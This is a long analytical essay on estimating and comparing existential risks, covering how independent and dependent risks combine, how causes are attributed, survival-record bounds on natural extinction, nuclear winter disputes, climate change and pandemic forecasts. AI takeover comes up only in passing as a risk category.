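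Few people reason this way unprompted. When Elga and his co-authors asked 783 people to divide a hypothetical budget among three independent risks, they gave too little weight to how low the chance of surviving each risk was. In a later online discussion, Elga agreed with a critic that differences in survival chances have only a modest effect when every risk is below 10%. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small cut in the larger risk improves overall survival only 1.1 times as much as an equal cut in the smaller one.

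For independent risks, the elimination effects are proportional to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). *A critique of The Precipice* compares an illustrative AI risk of 1 in 6 with an asteroid risk of 1 in 100,000 and concludes that removing the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable. That is roughly the ratio of the probabilities, while the ratio of the odds, and so of the elimination effects, is 20,000. The difference is too small to change anyone's priorities, so plain probabilities are good enough for risks of this size, provided that the risks are independent.

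### How the horizon changes the ranking

The table compares the chance of catastrophe from a 5% transition risk in thirty years' time with that from a state risk of 0.05% a year, each on its own.

| Years from now | Transition risk | State risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 5% | 9.5% |

The state risk is larger until the transition happens. The transition risk is then larger until about year 103, when the state risk permanently overtakes it. Because that crossing is close to a century, a forecaster who picked 100 years as a round number would find the two risks about equal, while one who picked 50 or 200 years would find one clearly larger. The superforecasters' extinction forecasts follow the same pattern, with nuclear weapons as the largest risk by 2030 and AI as the largest by 2050.

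A state risk that never falls makes catastrophe certain over an unlimited period. The state risk causes the catastrophe in about 95% of futures, and the transition causes it in about 5%. Removing the transition risk would not lower the eventual total, because the state risk would eventually cause a catastrophe in those 5% of futures too. Over the first century, however, removing the transition risk lowers the total by 4.8 points.

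The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people overestimate the value of reducing risk when they look at cumulative risk instead of the risk in a given period, or when they ignore background risk. In the example, humanity would still face the state risk after the transition risk was removed. At a state risk of 0.05% a year, humanity could expect to last about another 2,000 years, so removing a 5% chance of losing them would add roughly 100 years on average. If the state risk were ten times higher, removing the same transition risk would add only about 10 years.

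### Risk that no named cause accounts for

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1%, but their medians for the five named hazards add up to only 0.47%, which leaves more than half of the total without a named cause. AI's 0.38% is 38% of the total but 81% of the named hazards' sum, so a chart that left out the remainder would more than double AI's apparent share.

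Some of the remainder may reflect real worries about hazards that the organisers didn't list, or about a collapse with so many causes that it fits under no heading. But some of it may come from the use of medians. Suppose three forecasters each give a different hazard 1% and the other two zero. All three put the total at 1%, so the median total is 1%, yet the median for every single hazard is zero. The whole 1% would then be unassigned, even though each forecaster attributed all of their risk to a listed hazard.

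Subtracting the separate risks from the total can also leave a negative remainder. The specialists' median estimates of a global catastrophe from each hazard add up to almost 24%, or combine to about 22% if the hazards are independent, but the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 20%. Different specialists answered for each hazard, so no individual's estimates were necessarily inconsistent.

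Ord avoids an unexplained remainder by giving estimates for "unforeseen" and "other" human-made risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of danger in the "other" category: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Since these share a risk of 1 in 50, at least one must have a risk of 0.4% or more, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. It is odd that Ord doesn't list a risk of this size separately.

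Together the two categories make up 28% of the sum of Ord's estimates. Leaving them out would raise AI's share from 53% to 73%. Dividing them among the named hazards in proportion to each hazard's estimate would also give AI 73%, and would assume that unknown dangers resemble the known ones. Listing the two categories separately is better because it avoids this assumption.

### One catastrophe with two causes

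Some hazards are clearly not independent. AI could help a terrorist design a pathogen, and a war between great powers could push governments into using an AI they know is unsafe. Such an event would have two causes, and an analyst would have to decide which risk to count it under.

Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the coming century, 100 of which end in an existential catastrophe:

| How the catastrophe happens | Futures |
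|---|---|
| AI alone | 30 |
| A pandemic without help from AI | 25 |
| War alone | 5 |
| AI helps someone cause a pandemic | 30 |
| War leads to hasty, unsafe AI | 10 |

We assume that the catastrophes in the last two rows need both causes, so removing either one would save humanity. The total risk is 10% however we classify these catastrophes. The next table divides this total in four ways, in percentage points.

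| Method | AI | Pandemics | War | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| Last cause | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Cause elimination | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| Equal split | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Two analysts can agree about every possible future and still rank the risks differently, only because they classify catastrophes differently. An analyst who classifies each catastrophe by what started the chain of events ranks AI far above the other risks, while one who classifies it by what finally did the damage ranks pandemics above AI.

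Cause elimination counts a mixed catastrophe under both of its causes, because removing either one would prevent it. Its row therefore adds up to 14 points instead of 10. With Ord's independent risks, the eleven elimination effects add up to about one point less than the total, because removing one cause doesn't prevent a catastrophe that another cause would produce alone.

The equal split is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. A cause's Shapley value is how far the total falls when that cause is removed, averaged over every possible order of removing the causes. AI, pandemics and war can be removed in six orders. Removing AI lowers the total by 7 points in the two orders where it goes first, by 4 when only pandemics have gone before it, by 6 when only war has, and by 3 in the two orders where it goes last. The average of 7, 7, 4, 6, 3 and 3 is 5, so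 AI's Shapley value is 5 points. For catastrophes with two necessary causes, this method gives half to each.

The equal split treats both causes alike, and its shares add up to the total risk, so it suits a pie chart. But in this example, no action aimed at a single cause would lower the risk by exactly the share assigned to that cause. The elimination effects are more useful for deciding what to prevent. They add up to more than the total, which is harmless as long as nobody reads them as shares.

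An observer could in principle identify the first and last causes from what happened, but calculating an elimination effect also requires knowing what would have happened without that cause. If 10 of the 30 AI-assisted pandemics would have occurred even without AI, removing AI would save 60 futures instead of 70.

Even very large amounts of medical data do not solve this problem. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) presents a theorem that for any set of dependent risks there is an independent set with exactly the same hazard rate for each cause. Analysts can't tell the two apart using records of when people died and of what. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) adds that analysts need untestable assumptions to work out the timing of each cause in isolation. Existential risk researchers don't have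 comparable records of deaths to analyse. If a forecaster gives only one probability per hazard, readers can't know how far the total would fall without AI unless someone asks the forecaster that separately.

### What different authors file under AI

Published estimates of AI risk use different rules for which scenarios count as AI risk, often without stating them. Ord says he focuses on an AI system seizing control because he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future run by AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes either of these, or AI that destabilises nuclear strategy.

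The model in *The Economics of p(doom)* covers only an AI takeover. It leaves out accidents and misuse, and Growiec and Prettner note that the total risk from AI must be greater than their analysis allows for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* is much broader. Its six AI risks include geopolitical risk and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons made with AI's help. The Lancet Commission's category of malicious AI also includes AI-made biological weapons.

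*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry to a 2023 essay contest, estimates an 11.7% chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Humans losing control of an AI accounts for 5.7 percentage points. The other 6.0 come from catastrophes in which humans keep control, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. Classifying catastrophes by their last cause could therefore move up to about half of the AI risk to other categories.

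The split also depends on how the model classifies mixed cases. If a power-seeking AI damages public reasoning and this leads to nuclear war, the model counts the result as loss of control. The even split is not strong evidence about the world, because it comes from multiplying rough guesses. But adding this essay's 11.7% for AI to estimates for nuclear war and pandemics that already include AI's influence would count many of the same catastrophes twice.

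### Shared risk factors

In the example above, war does most of its harm through AI. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. *Existential risk factor* defines a security factor as something that lowers that chance.

A shared risk factor makes hazards more likely to occur together. Suppose a great-power war has a 20% chance of happening this century, and two hazards each have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if there is a war and a 5% chance if there isn't. Each hazard then has a 10% chance overall. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%. But war raises both risks, so if they are otherwise independent, the chance is 51% with a war and 9.75% without one, or 18% overall. Guaranteeing peace would lower the total to 9.75%, while removing either hazard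 would lower it to 10%, even though war would not appear in a list of the two hazards.

Ord made an estimate of this kind in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He guessed that eliminating the chance of great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. This is roughly 17 times his estimate for nuclear war, so most of the danger he sees in great-power war must come through other hazards.

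Ord's table already includes those 1.7 points, mostly under AI and engineered pandemics if those are the risks that war makes worse, so a twelfth row for war would count them twice. The figures for several risk factors also can't be added together. Ord points out that the factors overlap, so eliminating a second factor after the first achieves less than its own figure suggests.

Ord doubts that double catastrophes, such as climate change weakening humanity before a pandemic finishes it off, contribute much to the total risk, though people often imagine risk factors this way. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. He also considers a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that would make an existential natural pandemic ten times as likely. Given his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, this would add less than 0.005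 percentage points to the total.

A risk factor matters much more when it slightly worsens a large risk. Ord suggested that ordinary climate change might strain governments and international relations enough to raise the risk from AI or engineered pandemics by a tenth. For AI alone, that would add about 0.9 percentage points, near the top of the 0.1% to 1% range he guessed for climate change as a risk factor. Anyone who thinks Ord's AI estimate is far too high should therefore also lower his figures for war and climate change as risk factors.

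Some factors are so broad that it is hard to say what removing them would mean. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2022) argues that many or all global risks depend on how well groups such as governments and scientific communities work together, so better group decisions would help reduce many of them. This is plausible, but "better decisions" doesn't describe a definite alternative world in the way that "no great-power war" does. Ord worries that the idea of risk factors could lead people to relabel almost any good cause as work on existential risk. Nobody can show that such a label is wrong unless the people using it say what alternative they have in mind.

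### When AI lowers other risks

PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* describes a survey of solar flares, supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI. The survey finds that AI most likely poses the highest risk of the four, but suggests that AI may also reduce the danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and solar flares.

If so, AI's own risk overstates what humanity would gain from never building it. If AI halves the risk of an engineered pandemic, Ord's 3.3% would be 6.7% in a world without AI, and removing AI would lower his total by only 6.0 percentage points instead of 9.1. If AI instead doubles that risk, the figure would be 1.7% without AI, and removing AI would lower the total by 10.7 points. Ord's table would list AI at 10% and engineered pandemics at 3.3% in both cases.

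The effect of removing AI risk also depends on whether AI is banned or made safe. A ban would remove AI's dangers and any protection it gives, while making AI safe would remove only the dangers. If AI halves pandemic risk, a ban lowers the total risk by 6.0 points and making AI safe lowers it by 9.1. Comparisons between AI and nuclear war should therefore specify which of the two they assume. The distinction matters less for nuclear weapons if they do little to protect people, but the same problem arises if they deter great-power wars.

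None of these calculations includes what humanity might gain from AI apart from safety. The EA Forum's entry on *total existential risk* points out that some risks are more likely in worlds where humanity has a great deal of potential. Its main example is AI, which adds to the risk but could also help humanity achieve that potential. A ranking based only on effects on total risk therefore penalises AI relative to asteroids, because it leaves out AI's possible benefits and asteroids have none.

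## How large are nuclear, climate and natural risks?

Humans have faced asteroids, volcanic eruptions and natural diseases for as long as they have existed, and their long survival limits how high the risk from those hazards could plausibly be. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and humans have never lived with as much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as there is today. The past provides much less evidence about these newer dangers, so estimates of them depend on forecasts and models.

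### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, work out how high the natural extinction rate could be, given how long humans have survived. Their result also covers undiscovered natural hazards, because the method doesn't need a list of known ones.

If the extinction rate is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−*μt*). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would have only a 10% chance of lasting that long at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one in a million chance at 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The 10% figure differs from the probability that the rate is as high as 1 in 87,000, which also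 depends on what someone believed about the rate beforehand.

A longer record gives a tighter bound. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which makes an extinction rate above 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, unlikely. Several *Homo* species died out during that time, so strictly this bound applies to the extinction of the whole genus. Ord's figures for supervolcanoes, asteroids and stellar explosions add up to about 1 in 10,000 per century, just below the bound.

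### Could the record be an illusion?

If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study their history. Anyone who studies their own species' past will therefore find that it survived, however dangerous that past was. If a species needs about 200,000 years to develop science, every species with scientists will find that it has survived at least that long, including the few that faced enormous risks and survived by luck.

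To see how much this matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a second random event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest version this also has a constant yearly rate, *θ*. The likelihood of an extinction rate *μ* then becomes

exp(−*μt*) × [1 + (*μ*/*θ*)(1 − exp(−*θt*))].

If science usually develops quickly, *θ* is large, so the bracket is close to 1 and the bias disappears. If science develops extremely slowly, the bracket approaches 1 + *μt*. Even then, the bound of 1 in 87,000 only loosens to about 1 in 50,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

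The effect is small because a species that faces a high extinction rate has to develop science quickly or not at all. If species typically died out after 1,000 years and needed a million years to develop science, the rare species that succeeded would usually do so within its first thousand years or so, and its scientists would find that their species had a short history. Humanity's history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate.

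This reply fails if science cannot develop early. If it always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that survives long enough to develop it sees the same record, so the record contains no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find such a fixed timetable implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is less than 1 in 100 million, and they think an unusually early start to science must be more likely than that. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. That shows the timing could vary by 100,000 years, but not that science could have developed within the first 10,000 years.

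Other species provide better evidence, because scientists could exist whether or not those species had died out. The highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors cite is about 1 in 560,000 a year per species, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both are consistent with the bounds by a wide margin.

A more serious limitation is that the bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning by the risk researcher Baum that the bounds ignore how old hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Air travel can spread a natural disease much further than before, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bounds are still useful in such cases, because anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has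 to explain how modern conditions made it at least 14 times as dangerous as is consistent with the survival record.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

The table shows how often the main natural hazards occur, using intervals from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and from ÓhÉigeartaigh. The last column converts each interval into a chance per century.

| Event | Average interval (years) | Chance per century |
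|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Eruption on the scale of Toba | 60,000 to 6 million | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 32 million | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 320,000 |
| Nearby stellar explosion | 100 to 500 million | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 5 million |

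The long-run average now overstates the risk from asteroids, because astronomers have tracked about 95% of those more than 1 km wide. This should cut the chance of an unexpected impact about twentyfold, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. The published estimate for the coming century, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from Ord, is 1 in 120,000. Most impacts of that size would probably not cause extinction. The asteroid that struck when the dinosaurs died out was about 10 km wide, and some researchers think a few human populations would survive even an impact that large.

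Supervolcanoes are harder to assess because estimates of their frequency differ widely. An older estimate was one eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres every 1.1 million years, and a newer estimate is one every 17,000 years. If the newer figure is right, humans have lived through about a dozen of these eruptions, so they can't usually be fatal to the species. The Toba eruption in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, was the most severe in 2 million years. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it, which is evidence against some researchers' earlier view that it nearly wiped out humanity.

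Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes looks high against these figures. For it to be right, about 6% of eruptions like Toba would have to cause existential catastrophe, even at the highest frequency in the table. At the lowest frequency, his estimate is six times the chance that such an eruption happens. Flood basalts, lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, have contributed to several mass extinctions but are too rare to add much to the risk this century.

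### Forecasts of nuclear war

The survival formula gives a very weak bound on the risk of nuclear war. After 81 years without one, an annual rate above about 2.8% looks unlikely, but even at a rate of 1% there would have been a 44% chance of no war in that time. Most published figures therefore come from asking people to estimate the risk.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects earlier surveys and converts their estimates to yearly rates. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or 0.68% a year. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack came, but that is weak evidence about their judgement, since their estimate implied an 80% chance of no attack.

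In their own 2024 survey, they asked about a much larger event, nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median forecast probability of this happening by 2045 was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Pessimists mentioned conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons technology and weaker arms control. Optimists pointed to deterrence, and some thought that killing 10 million people would require extensive attacks on major cities, which they considered unlikely.

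Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians, with the middle half of the experts' forecasts running from 1% to 18.5%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.8% chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, while the 2024 group gave only 1% to a far less deadly outcome by 2045. The extra five years can't explain the difference, and the war in Ukraine had already begun when the first group answered. Changing the sample or the wording can, it seems, affect forecasts more than changing the death toll eightyfold.

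The experts expected the risk of nuclear catastrophe to depend heavily on a few events. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and said an invasion would roughly double the risk. Together, these answers imply that about half of the total risk comes from scenarios in which China invades. The experts also thought that six policies, including a crisis communications network between nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk.

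In the survey, the median expert would multiply their forecast of catastrophe by four, and the median superforecaster by 6.7, if somebody deliberately detonated a nuclear weapon by 2030, other than in a test. Applied to the groups' median forecasts, these multipliers give probabilities of roughly 20% and 7%. Most participants therefore thought a first nuclear strike would probably not lead to 10 million deaths.

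These answers are not very consistent with each other. The median expert gave a 1.0% chance of a deliberate strike by 2030 and a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent one, where a country wrongly believes it is under attack. At the same rates, the chance of either by 2045 would be about 8%. More than half of those strikes would then have to lead to catastrophe to match the 5% forecast, but the experts' conditional answers imply that only 15% to 20% would. Medians from separate questions needn't be consistent, and the danger might grow after 2030. But multiplying such answers together can give a risk several times lower than the same people's direct forecast.

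### Soot and famine

Most deaths from a large nuclear war might come from hunger, including in countries that no bomb hit. Burning cities produce soot. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years and block sunlight. Researchers call the resulting cold and darkness a nuclear winter.

The best-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from Xia and colleagues (2022), cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh. In their largest scenario, a war between the United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Crop production falls by about 90% at its lowest point, and more than 5 billion people starve. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 much smaller weapons, which kill 27 million people and release 5 million tonnes of soot. Crop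 production falls by about 7%, which could leave around 255 million people without food.

The number of people who starve depends on how survivors behave as well as on the amount of soot. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between India and Pakistan that produces 47 million tonnes of soot would cause about 2.5 billion deaths from famine, assuming that countries stop trading food and farmers don't switch to hardier crops. With the same amount of soot, there would be enough food for everybody if people ate the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. That much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but even partial cooperation could save many people.

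Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory question whether so much soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below about 12 km, where weather soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

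When they instead started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, they got results similar to those of earlier studies, so the two sides mostly agree about what soot does once it gets that high. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise traces the disagreement to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

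Critics including Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, objected that the Los Alamos simulations had too little fuel and too much wind, stopped too early, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in the rising smoke. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos group reran the simulation with a range of fuel loads and defended their wind speed and running time. They agreed that their fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

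The Los Alamos researchers conceded that condensation, which may be the most important point, needed more research. Later simulations found that moist smoke rises much higher than dry smoke, and that a relative humidity of about 50% can be enough to carry soot into the stratosphere. This considerably weakens the Los Alamos result if a firestorm forms, but it doesn't settle whether concrete cities would burn in a firestorm.

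*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) finds less severe effects than earlier studies but does not rule out cooling. It estimates that soot would affect the Earth's heat balance for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in the earlier studies, and that the amount of cooling would depend heavily on what the smoke contains.

A National Academies committee independently reviewed the subject at the request of the US Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It did no modelling of its own and did not predict the outcome of any particular war. It found that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next, and is relatively large for fires and their emissions and for how ecosystems and people would respond. The committee considered it more plausible that countries would use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its largest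 scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's largest war.

The dispute with Los Alamos is about a small regional war, so it doesn't refute the estimates for thousands of warheads, but those estimates rely on the same poorly measured quantities. Nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and no US federal agency has set up the research programme that the academies recommended, according to the notice for a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon (CISAC, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026). A United Nations scientific panel will report in 2027 (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*).

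Other environmental effects seem to kill far fewer people than famine. Soot damages the ozone layer, which lets through more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 deaths from skin cancer over the following century. Ultraviolet damage to crops could matter more, but researchers have not yet quantified it.

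### Would the survivors recover?

Even in Xia's largest scenario, around a billion people survive the first two years. Wheat still grows fairly well in Australia, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself if all its trade ended. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot, using foods people could still produce with little sunlight. Those plans depend on how well industry, energy supplies and trade keep functioning.

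The Nuclear Threat Initiative's white paper *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in water, power, trade and finance that overwhelm governments. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. We can't tell from these arguments how likely a collapse is to be permanent.

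### Multiplying the steps together

For a war between the United States and Russia, the yearly existential risk is roughly

*P* = *w* × *e* × *s* × *n*.

Here *w* is the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, *e* is the chance that such a war is, or becomes, a full exchange between the United States and Russia, *s* is the chance that it causes a severe nuclear winter, and *n* is the chance that humanity never recovers. Direct deaths and famine deaths are numbers of people rather than probabilities, so they affect the result through *n*. Recovery is less likely when fewer people survive.

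| Step | Low | Example | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*, large nuclear war (per year) | 0.05% | 0.24% | 1% |
| *e*, full US–Russian exchange | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| *s*, severe nuclear winter | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| *n*, no recovery | 0.1% | 1% | 7% |

The example value for *w* is the experts' median from Williams and colleagues, and the low and high values correspond to the middle half of the experts' forecasts. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* cites two models that also give about 1% a year, but that figure is for full-scale nuclear war, so it should be used without *e*.

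The experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five regional conflicts, one of them between Russia and NATO. The 20% for *e* is therefore generous, because it assumes that every nuclear catastrophe in that conflict becomes a full exchange. The other values for *e*, and all the values for *s*, are guesses. The 1% for *n* lies between the 0.1% that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use in an illustration and the roughly 7%, for extinction alone, implied by the median forecasts of the tournament's nuclear specialists.

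Multiplying the example values gives 0.0024 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0000024, or about 1 in 420,000 a year and 1 in 4,200 over a century. Matching Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century would require *n* to be about 4%. The example's estimate may be too low because it leaves out wars elsewhere, such as a large one between India and Pakistan.

Using all the low values gives 1 in 4 million for the century, and using all the high ones gives about 1 in 29. The largest contributor to that spread is *n*, which varies by a factor of 70, compared with 20 for *w* and 10 each for *e* and *s*. It also has the least evidence behind it, because there has never been a global collapse to study. Forecasters, by contrast, can practise on short-term questions about war, and researchers could burn buildings and measure the smoke. If the Los Alamos findings also held for large wars, however, *s* might be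 close to zero and would matter more than anything else in the table.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors argue that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, using the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars end in extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk.

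That comparison uses Kennedy's odds of war, which were for an exceptionally dangerous year. The example above also assumes that 0.1% of large nuclear wars end in existential catastrophe, but it puts the chance of war at 0.24% a year. The resulting risk, about 1 in 420,000 a year, is well below their upper bound of 1 in 87,000 for natural risks and only about twice their tightest bound of 1 in 870,000. Nuclear war is probably still the greater risk, because the actual natural rate may be much lower than these bounds, but the difference is smaller than Kennedy's odds suggest.

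### Climate change

Climate change ranks high for damage because much of the harm is already under way or very likely. Further warming will bring worse droughts, floods, heatwaves and famines, and ÓhÉigeartaigh expects major effects on global mortality. People live in a very wide range of climates, so warming could cause extinction only if it made nearly all of them uninhabitable or destroyed the food supply everywhere. The National Academies note that warming, unlike the sudden cooling after a nuclear war, is slow enough to leave time for adaptation. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low.

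The remaining worry is extreme warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a "likely" range of 2.5–4 °C for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, which leaves some chance of more. Methane from thawing permafrost could add to the warming. In one model, low-lying clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and the planet warms by a further 8 °C. Its developers stress that the model is very uncertain.

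Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a much more alarming estimate from 2009, a 1% chance of 20 °C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for humans. That is ten times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change this century. But it predates the narrower range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and warming on that scale would take far longer than a century. Economists who study climate damage have paid more attention to such extremes than most researchers who estimate extinction risk have.

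The loss of species and ecosystems is also expected to cause great harm, but it has no clear route to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a review by Kareiva and Carranza, who think civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as a 90% loss of biodiversity happened. Ord is more cautious and treats environmental damage as a possible source of unidentified threats.

Kemp and colleagues call the worst climate outcomes "dangerously unexplored". They argue that climate change could worsen other threats as well as do harm directly, and that estimates of the direct risk miss these indirect effects. Failed harvests, for instance, might contribute to a war or leave a country less able to cope with a pandemic. Because these effects are little studied, a low estimate that covers only heat, floods and crop losses is less reassuring, though the lack of research doesn't show that the effects are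 large.

Suppose climate change raises the yearly chance of a large nuclear war by a tenth, from 0.24% to about 0.26%. Over a century, the chance of a war that kills 10 million people rises by about 2 percentage points, which is a serious increase. But in the example above, the existential risk from nuclear war rises by only about 0.002 points. The same proportional rise in Ord's AI risk would add about 0.9 points.

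## How large is the biological risk?

A pandemic can begin naturally, through a laboratory accident, or through the deliberate release of a pathogen. Researchers have centuries of death tolls for natural pandemics but very little data on accidents and attacks. This gap matters because most of the estimated danger comes from pathogens that people have modified. Ord estimates that the existential risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the risk from natural ones.

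### What the records cover

For natural disease, forecasters can at least start from history. Williams reports that teams in the 2022 tournament usually put the historical chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If that rate continued, the chance by 2100 would be 20–24%. The superforecasters' median forecast was only about 3.6%, so most of them must have thought that the risk had fallen a lot. The teams mentioned antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance as reasons. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease already common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. Today a pathogen would probably have to be new to everyone to kill on that scale. But faster travel and older populations increase the risk.

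The main figure for accidents comes from a risk assessment rather than a count of past pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance of starting a global pandemic. Past accidents are also difficult to count. Williams says that forecasters disagreed about whether to include suspected laboratory escapes and near misses. The tournament's organisers planned to count uncertain cases as fractions, so an outbreak with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory would count as 0.3.

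Deliberate attacks have been fairly frequent but small. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anybody. Leigh's lecture, which the Australian Treasury published, cites another count of 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. States have done more harm. Historians record 18 confirmed or possible uses of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, and one attack started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, less than a thousandth of 1% of today's world population.

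### Extending the curve

To estimate the chance of a pandemic much worse than any on record, researchers often fit a curve to past death tolls and follow it to larger ones. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, did this with epidemics from the last 2,500 years. They concluded that the largest death tolls follow a power law. The chance that an epidemic kills more than *x* people, given that it kills more than some threshold *u*, is then

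*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*u*/*x*)^*α*.

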